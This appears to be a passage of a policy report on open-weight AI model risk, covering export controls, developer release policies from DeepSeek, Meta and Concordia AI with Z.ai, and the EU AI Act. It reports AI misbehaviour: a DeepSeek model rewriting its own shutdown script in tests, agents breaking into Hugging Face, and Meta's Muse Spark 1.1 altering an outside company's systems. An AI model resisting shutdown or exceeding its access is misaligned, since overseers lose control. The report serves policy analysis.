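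Chip controls come earlier in the pathway. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that such controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China must now identify who is using the chips, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI Technology* (2026). These rules could slow the training of the next model, whether or not its developer publishes the weights.

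The effect of acting against distillation is less certain. Amodei thinks distillation lets China build better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow. In September, American security agencies linked six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, to large-scale distillation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. But Nathan Lambert doubts that Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out. That timing does not rule out distillation from older models.

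State influence can also reach users through the models' answers. A Chinese model hosted by an American company may still give answers that deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as fact. Limiting US companies' use of Chinese models would keep such answers out of American products, but not products elsewhere. A company that notices such answers can also retrain the model or choose another one.

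### Whose business the safety arguments protect

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-weight developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed-weight models and compete with cheaper Chinese models. An Axios source said that leading AI developers or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open weight models*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, although OpenAI had signed the industry letter.

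The signatories have commercial interests too. Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their cloud services, and NVIDIA sells chips to the companies that run them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

These motives are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether a particular measure would work. Amodei himself says a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and would not prevent misuse. So Anthropic and its critics agree about a ban, the measure that would most obviously benefit Anthropic.

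They have more to disagree about in his proposal for mandatory testing. A closed-weight developer could use filters and monitoring to pass, but an open-weight developer would have to show that its model was safe even with the safeguards removed. The same test could therefore block an open-weight model and allow an equally capable closed one. That would be justified if the test measured a serious danger, but a badly chosen threshold would only protect the closed developer. Publishing the threshold and the results would let outsiders judge whether blocking the open-weight model was justified.

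Exempting open-weight models from testing can also distort competition. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. If the government asks only closed-weight developers to submit to testing, their Chinese rivals avoid the cost and delay.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

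In August 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people worried about open-weight models should not yet use their political influence to push for restrictions. He wrote that governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after one happens, so campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

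Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking does not meet it, because governments would step in long before the internet collapsed, though criminals might first do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models. He also values open weights because they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms, and he wants to give defenders of open weights a chance to be right.

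He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. AI will make an attack twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times more effective. Someone might then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and governments would respond by banning dangerous models.

This requires an attack to happen between those two levels of capability. Suppose AI-assisted biological attacks occur at random, once every two years on average, and models take two years to get from the lower level to the higher. The chance of at least one warning is then 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. If models take six months instead, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent.

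Alexander acknowledges this problem and replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. With two attacks a year, the chance of a warning within six months rises back to 63 per cent. He also expects hacking alone to alarm governments into acting. Both replies are plausible, but nobody knows the rates. Investigators would also have to discover that an attacker had used an open-weight model, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine.

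He finds some comfort in the record of past biological attacks by non-state groups, in which the median number of deaths is zero. But a median is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed a million people, the median would still be zero, while the average would be 10,000.

People who think these risks are underestimated can also argue that a response after the warning might fail. A ban would not remove models that people had already downloaded, and Chinese developers might ignore an American ban. If Amodei is right that biological defences take years to build, a government that started building them immediately after the first attack could still be too late.

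Waiting is therefore easier to defend for hacking than for a pandemic, because hacking attacks are frequent and victims can usually recover. Alexander does not object to policies that are worthwhile for other reasons, even if they also hinder open-weight models. Governments could require DNA suppliers to screen orders without waiting for an attack or restricting any model.

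## Release rules written by DeepSeek, Z.ai and other open-weight developers

Several developers of open-weight models have written down in advance what would make them withhold a model's weights. Such policies became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which the company takes stated precautions if a model's abilities pass a stated threshold. A company can adopt such a rule without waiting for a law or a first disaster, but it can rewrite the rule at any time.

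### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when its Llama models were among the most widely used open-weight models. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then worked back to "threat scenarios" describing how someone might cause each one. The outcomes included a fully automated break-in to a company network protected by good security practice, and the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

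Meta's decision depended on how much a model would contribute to a scenario. If the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario, Meta rated the risk "critical" and would stop development. If the model gave significant help but not enough to complete the scenario, Meta rated the risk "high" and would not release it. Meta could release a model of "moderate" risk with suitable precautions.

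This was close to a full threat model because it named harms, actors and steps. The word "uniquely" also made existing tools the baseline, so a model that helped with a scenario no more than those tools did would not count as critical, however harmful the scenario.

Meta has since moved to a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Tse and colleagues cite the second version of that framework as an example of a developer admitting that methods for monitoring released weights are still underdeveloped.

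### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek had published little about safety before 2026. In September 2025 a source told the South China Morning Post that the company tested its models internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*), but DeepSeek did not publish the results. The documentation for V3.2, released that December, did not mention any pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. In July 2026 the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and that DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models. The Russian newspaper АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* ("DeepSeek changed its mind about being open") contrasts those remarks with what followed.

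On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". In it, the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but, for the first time, set conditions under which it would keep a model's weights private.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest available open-weight model and with the leading closed-weight models. Based on these comparisons, it assigns the model one of three levels, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes in detail in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

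| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without the service's filters and explicit approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the world's best | DeepSeek may not publish unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety |

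A red line is an outcome or ability that a developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The margin of safety is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards.

DeepSeek tests what the model can do, whether it will do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. The safeguard result can differ between the company's online service and a download, so DeepSeek decides on the two separately. Before publishing weights, it also repeats the tests with the service's filters switched off, according to 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for a Beijing newspaper.

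Switching off the filters makes the tested system more like a downloaded copy. The test is still milder than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, because it leaves the model's own refusals in place.

### A model that excels only at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is unusually good at hacking but otherwise unremarkable. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a greater ability to cause harm.

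| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed-weight model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 47 | 52 | 68 | L1 |
| Average | 55 | 57.5 | 71 | – |

DeepSeek sets a level for each area and ignores the overall ranking. The new model's hacking score alone is therefore enough to block publication of the weights unless DeepSeek can show a margin of safety. A rule based on average scores would let the model through, because its average is below that of the strongest open-weight model.

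Suppose the model complies with 70 of 100 requests for help with an attack when there are no other safeguards, and the filters on DeepSeek's service reduce that number to 5. DeepSeek could reasonably approve the online service, where it can also close the accounts of people who keep trying, but withhold the weights.

According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek could then postpone releasing the weights, substitute a different version or limit particular abilities. Suppose it limits the model's hacking ability and brings the hacking score down to 60. The model is now below the strongest open-weight model in all four areas, so it is at L1 and DeepSeek may publish it. But if an attacker can restore the missing skill with a few days of training, the model is in practice still at L3. To discover this, DeepSeek would have to try restoring the skill itself before release.

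### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI published a framework with Z.ai that goes further than DeepSeek's policy in describing the world into which a developer releases a model. In it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, for what, and under whose supervision | Uses vary widely, and often nobody supervises them |
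| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, faults in the model and human error | Every kind of actor gains access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards, especially at a bottleneck | The developer has to consider what a well-resourced actor could get out of it by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can use the model too |

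The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the dimensions together instead of testing each one separately, and they give no formula.

Under threat source, the framework lists four tiers of actor, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's own. A developer can admit a security company to a hosted service and turn away an anonymous customer, but it cannot publish weights for only one tier. Tse and colleagues expect the direct danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power, but those actors can pass an altered version on to everyone else.

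After weighing the four dimensions, the developer puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or approved uses, or offer it through an API while it assesses whether to publish the weights.
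- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

The yellow zone is harder to apply to open weights than to a hosted service, because the identity checks and limits on use that can make a risk tolerable stop working once anyone can download the model. A developer that moves a yellow model to full publication therefore needs a reason to think it has become green, beyond having finished the planned stages. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses by the rest of society.

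Under the framework, developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data or methods, the model's design, the tools it can use or how it is released. A developer that has cleared a model for use on its website would therefore have to test it again before publishing the weights, much as DeepSeek's separate approvals require.

### How resilience moves the threshold

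Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals with a particular model would make 500 attempts a month to break into a country's hospitals, and the health service could cope with 20 successful break-ins. If the hospitals stop 90 per cent of attempts, 50 succeed and the model is over the threshold. Better patching and monitoring that stopped 98 per cent would cut successful break-ins to 10, putting the same model under the threshold. A later model that doubled the attempts to 1,000 would raise successful break-ins to 20 even with those better defences, so defences would have to keep improving for releases to continue.

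Better defences allow more openness, as Bernardi and colleagues argued. A developer may have reason to delay a release until operators have fixed a class of flaws.

It is hard to decide whose resilience should count. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but downloaded weights can reach every society. A model that British hospitals could withstand might do great damage in a country where hospitals run old software and have no security staff. Judging by the best-protected country would leave the others exposed, but a developer that judged by the least-protected one might never release a capable model. The right standard may depend on the harm. A cyberattack on a hospital mostly harms people nearby, but a contagious disease can spread between countries, so weak biological defences in one country put people everywhere at risk.

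Resilience can also fall after a release that was justified at the time, for example if a government cuts its disease surveillance.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations.

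This order let people look for serious problems while Z.ai could still act on them. But the account comes from Z.ai's own release statement, and Z.ai staff helped write the framework that presents it as an example. Tse and colleagues do not report what the partners found or what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

Without a stated criterion for stopping publication, outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai's staged release was a test or only a delay. The stages gave defenders two weeks' notice, which has some value, but they protected the public against a dangerous model only if a bad result from the partners would have stopped publication. Z.ai could make this clear by stating the criterion before its next staged release begins.

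### Describing the attacker before the test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared as a paper in August 2026, classifies attackers in more detail, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each attribute has several tiers, which draw on research into terrorism, biological weapons and computer crime.

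Two invented attackers show why a single scale of resources can mislead.

| Attribute | A virologist acting alone | A ransomware gang |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can use an AI model but not alter one | Can alter a model and build tools around it |
| Prior knowledge | Expert in viruses | Expert in breaking into networks |
| Organisational capacity | One person | Members with separate jobs |
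| Operational infrastructure | Access to a university laboratory | Rented servers and ways to launder money |
| Money | A salary | Income from ransoms |
| Time horizon | Years | Weeks |

The tiers in Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework mainly describe what people can do to a model. The virologist is therefore an ordinary user, in the lowest tier, although she is far more dangerous in biology than a skilled programmer who has never worked in a laboratory. A developer that used the tiers to choose whom to test might recruit beginners and learn little about what someone with her expertise could do with the model.

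The paper compares such profiles to the analysis plans that medical researchers register before a trial. A developer that hasn't named an attacker in advance could find that its model helps trained biologists but not beginners, then claim it had only ever worried about beginners. Writing the profile beforehand makes that harder. A profile doesn't specify how much help to an attacker is too much, and the paper leaves acceptable levels of risk to later work.

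Such profiles would improve DeepSeek's levels, which, like the scores OpenAI used for gpt-oss, do not reflect how many attackers could afford to run a model.

### Does openness worsen loss of control?

DeepSeek and the Concordia–Z.ai framework differ on whether loss of control belongs in a rule for releasing weights. DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. According to 赵, its definition includes cases where models copy or improve themselves, deceive people, resist changes to their goals or seek power.

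Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of harms that openness increases because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Until then, they don't treat public weights as a reason for extra caution about this risk. The red lines they adopt from the earlier framework still include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would be in the red zone.

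DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the report on 25 November, according to an article for a Chinese technology outlet, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

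If the test rates carried over to real use, 1,000 similar situations would lead to 400 escape attempts on downloaded copies without guardrails and 120 on the hosted service. That is some evidence that openness matters, but an attempt in a test is not a successful escape, and someone running a copy at home can still shut it down. The result is also stronger evidence for the value of guardrails than for the danger of openness, since a closed-weight developer can leave its guardrails off too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, which had not published their weights.

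Openness may also worsen the risk of loss of control in other ways. If a hosted model starts resisting shutdown, its developer can withdraw it everywhere, but nobody can withdraw every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Someone could also deliberately train a model to resist shutdown. But loss of control is most plausible with the most capable models, which are mostly closed-weight, and open weights let independent researchers look inside a model for signs of deception. Tse and colleagues worry that a model could form a harmful intention in its internal reasoning while its answers look compliant. They want developers to disclose whether they monitor the full reasoning or only the answers.

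Tse and colleagues describe the evidence fairly, but their conclusion fits poorly with the rest of their framework. For hacking and biology, they tell open-weight developers to be more cautious because they cannot monitor or withdraw a published model. The same reasoning applies to a model that resists shutdown. DeepSeek's approach has little downside if the risk turns out to be small, because a model that is weak in this area stays at L1. A more direct test would measure how often a model interferes with its own shutdown before and after common kinds of user fine-tuning. A clear increase would be the evidence that Tse and colleagues are waiting for.

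Chinese officials have begun to take the danger more seriously. In September 2026 a national standards committee warned that the most powerful models could bypass their safeguards and resist being switched off. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to this change.

### Who checks the decision

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee to oversee its policy, and the committee must approve the publication of weights for any model at L2 or above. 程 reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The members understand the models well, but they all work for DeepSeek, and some build or sell the models they judge.

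Concordia AI's evaluation was external, but DeepSeek commissioned it. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines DeepSeek refers to and the framework Z.ai co-developed. It therefore advises two competing developers on their rules and tests at least one of them. A second evaluator that had not helped write the rules would be more likely to notice a fault in them.

DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, which describes a model and its limits, with every general-purpose model it releases. That could be a considerable improvement on usual practice in China. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them.

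Once DeepSeek publishes a model, anyone with enough hardware will be able to check whether it belonged at L1 or L2 by comparing it with the strongest earlier open-weight model. Outsiders cannot check an L3 decision in the same way, because DeepSeek records the margin of safety internally and, if it decides against publication, nobody outside the company has the weights.

DeepSeek may also have commercial reasons to withhold a model. Inc. Russia points out that keeping the most powerful models closed could make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud services. A company that withholds weights for profit can give the same explanation as one that does so for safety. Publishing the evidence behind the decision, without any dangerous detail, would help others tell the two motives apart.

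### How wide a margin is enough

DeepSeek has explained what a margin of safety is but not how large it must be, and there is no obvious unit for measuring it. The company says it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, so the experts have to estimate both the model's risk and the red line they compare it with.

Even with a numerical red line, a developer would have to allow for measurement error. Suppose DeepSeek decided not to publish any model that could solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solved 42 of 100. That is 8 percentage points below the red line, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 32 to 52 per cent (0.42 ± 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100)), which includes the red line. If the model solved 168 of 400 similar tasks, the rate would be the same, but the interval would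 run from about 37 to 47 per cent, entirely below the red line. The second result would support a decision to publish much better than the first.

That calculation accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. The margin also has to allow for attackers who get more out of the model than the testers did, and for better tools and training methods in later years. DeepSeek could retest a hosted model every few months and tighten its safeguards as the margin shrank, but the first margin for published weights has to last as long as people use the model. A useful policy would state how many points of future improvement the margin is meant to cover, and why.

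### When rivals raise the comparison level

Because DeepSeek compares its models with other companies' models, an unchanged model can move to a different level. For example, the hypothetical model that scored 82 at hacking could change level if DeepSeek kept its weights private while competitors' models improved.

| Month | What has happened | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed-weight model | Level of the model that scores 82 |
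|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek finishes the model | 65 | 80 | L3 |
| June | A closed-weight developer releases a better model | 65 | 90 | L2 |
| September | Another developer publishes stronger weights | 84 | 92 | L1 |

The change in September makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk. Attackers can by then download a better model, so withholding DeepSeek's would achieve little. The change in June is harder to justify. The best model attackers can download still scores 65, and publishing DeepSeek's would raise that to 82, just as it would have in January. The strongest argument for relaxing the rule in June is resilience, since defenders may have used the better closed-weight model to find and repair flaws. DeepSeek would need to check that they had made those repairs.

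Red lines are supposed to prevent a series of small steps from adding up to an unacceptable risk. At L2 and L3, DeepSeek must do a red-line analysis whatever its competitors do. IT之家 lists no such analysis for L1, although 程 reports that DeepSeek will not proceed with any release if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. If another developer had already published a model beyond a red line, a slightly weaker model from DeepSeek would start at L1, where the policy requires the least scrutiny. Requiring a red-line analysis at every level would close this gap. It would add little work for most models, since a model far below a red line should be easy to clear.

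As other companies' models improved, Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enabled an attack could weaken in the same way. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed-weight ones, but ask developers to review periodically whether the total rise in capability has changed the threshold for release.

A fixed red line binds only the company that adopts it, just as OpenAI's High threshold binds only OpenAI. DeepSeek would achieve little by withholding a model that was good at hacking if Alibaba or Moonshot published one that was just as good.

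## Legal duties: the EU AI Act and US review of frontier models

A law can bind DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot at once, which no company's policy can do. But lawmakers have to decide which models to cover before anyone knows what harm a particular model might do. A measurable property, such as the amount of computing used in training, is easier to write into law than a threat model. The European Union uses such a property to select models, then requires their developers to analyse named harms. The US government began a review in 2026 that focuses on one harm, hacking, and excludes all open-weight models.

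### How the EU decides which models to cover

The EU's AI Act places duties on any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

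Developers of these models must write technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer that uses a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

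To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let people use, modify and distribute it without monetisation, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. Kimi K3 would probably fail this test, because its licence requires some larger companies to negotiate an agreement with Moonshot first. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* warned that the exemption was ambiguous. Requiring public training data would exclude almost all open-weight models, but without that requirement risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission does not require the training data itself to be public, but the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk".

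The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and with a significant effect on the EU market. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. (For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.)

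| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues | 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | Normally not general-purpose |
| Invented model with 30 billion parameters | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, can use the open-source exemption |
| Invented model with 200 billion parameters | 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk, no exemption |

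A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

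Compute is a crude way to find dangerous models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and suggested also basing thresholds on capability. The 10²⁵ threshold also misses some harmful models. The older image generators that abusers alter almost certainly took far less compute to train, so the EU has to rely on other rules for them, such as its ban on AI-generated abuse imagery.

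### Risk scenarios in the Code of Practice

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act, its developer must address named harms by assessing and reducing those risks. The developer can show that it has done so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text, which Zacherl helped to draft as a vice-chair. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can use other adequate means to comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI and the French open-weight developer Mistral among the signatories, while Meta did not sign.

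Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, developers must always consider four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
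- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

DeepSeek's policy covers much the same four areas. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives abuse imagery as an example of where to look.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how it might come about, then traces the pathways to it. The Code calls this "systemic risk modelling" and notes that it is often called threat modelling. Before publishing the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, a developer might consider a scenario in which a ransomware gang downloads them, removes the model's refusals and attacks hospitals. The developer would have to test the model at least as skilfully as such a gang could, including by fine-tuning it, and then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

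It would compare the result with risk tiers defined beforehand, and could publish the weights only if the risk was acceptable with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, tests that missed part of what the model can do, and people who get round the safeguards. DeepSeek has explained less about its own margin, although the Code does not give a number either.

Developers decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, so a vague scenario could satisfy a lenient reader. The Code gives figures for only one kind of attacker, a team of outsiders trying to steal the weights. It describes about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Theft is no longer a concern once the weights are public, and each developer has to write its own profile of the people who might misuse the published model, such as a trained virologist or the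 ransomware gang.

### Measures that stop working after publication

Most of the Code is written for models that stay under their developer's control. It lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as one way to stage access, but several other measures lose their effect once people can download the parameters.

| Measure | Effect after the weights are public |
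|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Continues, until someone trains the missing knowledge back in |
| Training the model to refuse | Continues in unaltered copies only |
| Filtering requests and answers | Ends wherever the person running the model leaves the filters off |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Ends |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Ends, and the Code drops the duty at that point |
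| Monitoring use | Shrinks to what outsiders can see, such as public forums, known malware and code repositories |
| Reporting serious incidents | Continues, if the developer learns that its model played a part |
| Withdrawing or recalling the model | Stops new downloads from the developer, but leaves existing copies in use |

Security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This marginal-risk baseline makes sense for security because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

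The timing of the reports is a bigger problem for open weights. A signatory to the Code has to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with a shorter one in the meantime. This may be acceptable for a hosted model, because the developer can still change it or switch it off. If officials found a serious mistake in a report on published weights, it would be too late to prevent the release. For open-weight models, the Code should require the full report some weeks before publication.

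### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office can also evaluate a model before release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

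The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15 per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. A small developer of open-weight models therefore faces a much heavier maximum, relative to its size, than Google does.

The Commission first used its investigatory powers in late August, by sending developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests are legally binding and come before any formal proceedings. In October, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies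 with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20 others. She named OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies also had to answer.

The Commission did not name the Chinese companies, but some of these requests probably went to open-weight developers, since most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. By early October it had not announced a fine or restriction against any developer over open weights. For models put on the EU market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's original R1 and Meta's Llama 4, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

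### California's attempt to cover altered copies

California's legislature had tried a different way of combining model criteria with named harms in 2024. Its Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. The bill's duties concerned "critical harms", which it defined to include mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

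Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled such a harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning was a very large project costing more than $10 million. An open-weight developer would therefore have remained responsible for most altered copies.

Meta and other supporters of open models objected that developers could not control what other people did with downloaded models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* similarly argues that a broad duty of care favours closed models because it disproportionately burdens open-weight developers, who cannot see how people use their models. Some critics also feared that developers would have to be able to shut down every copy, but the final bill limited that duty to copies the developer controlled.

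The objection about altered copies was only partly right. Reasonable care does not require preventing every misuse, and a developer could have prepared for alteration by testing an altered version before release, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. But nobody knew how much testing a court would consider reasonable, and a small developer might have kept its weights private to avoid the legal risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings.

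The EU requires less of the original developer after release. The developer must consider likely alterations before publishing the weights, but is not automatically responsible for everything people later do with them. Someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the training intended to restore hazardous biology knowledge used about 300 million tokens, against 550 billion in the original training. That is roughly 0.05 per cent, about 600 times below the threshold. The threshold spares thousands of harmless hobbyists from paperwork, but it also exempts nearly everyone who removes a safeguard.

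### The US review of closed models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that three agencies had 60 days to decide which models to cover, with a focus on cybersecurity. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence.

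Officials settled the framework's details by early August, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who had heard about it privately. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, as measured by benchmarks. Open-weight models are exempt whether they come from the United States or China.

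The trigger is thus closer to a named harm than the EU's compute threshold is, but it covers only one harm. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also exceptionally good at hacking. Releasing a model's weights removes most later opportunities to intervene, and it also takes the model out of the review altogether.

### For and against including open weights

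Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US government's AI risk review to include open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached and altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no reason to test it less rigorously because of that plan.

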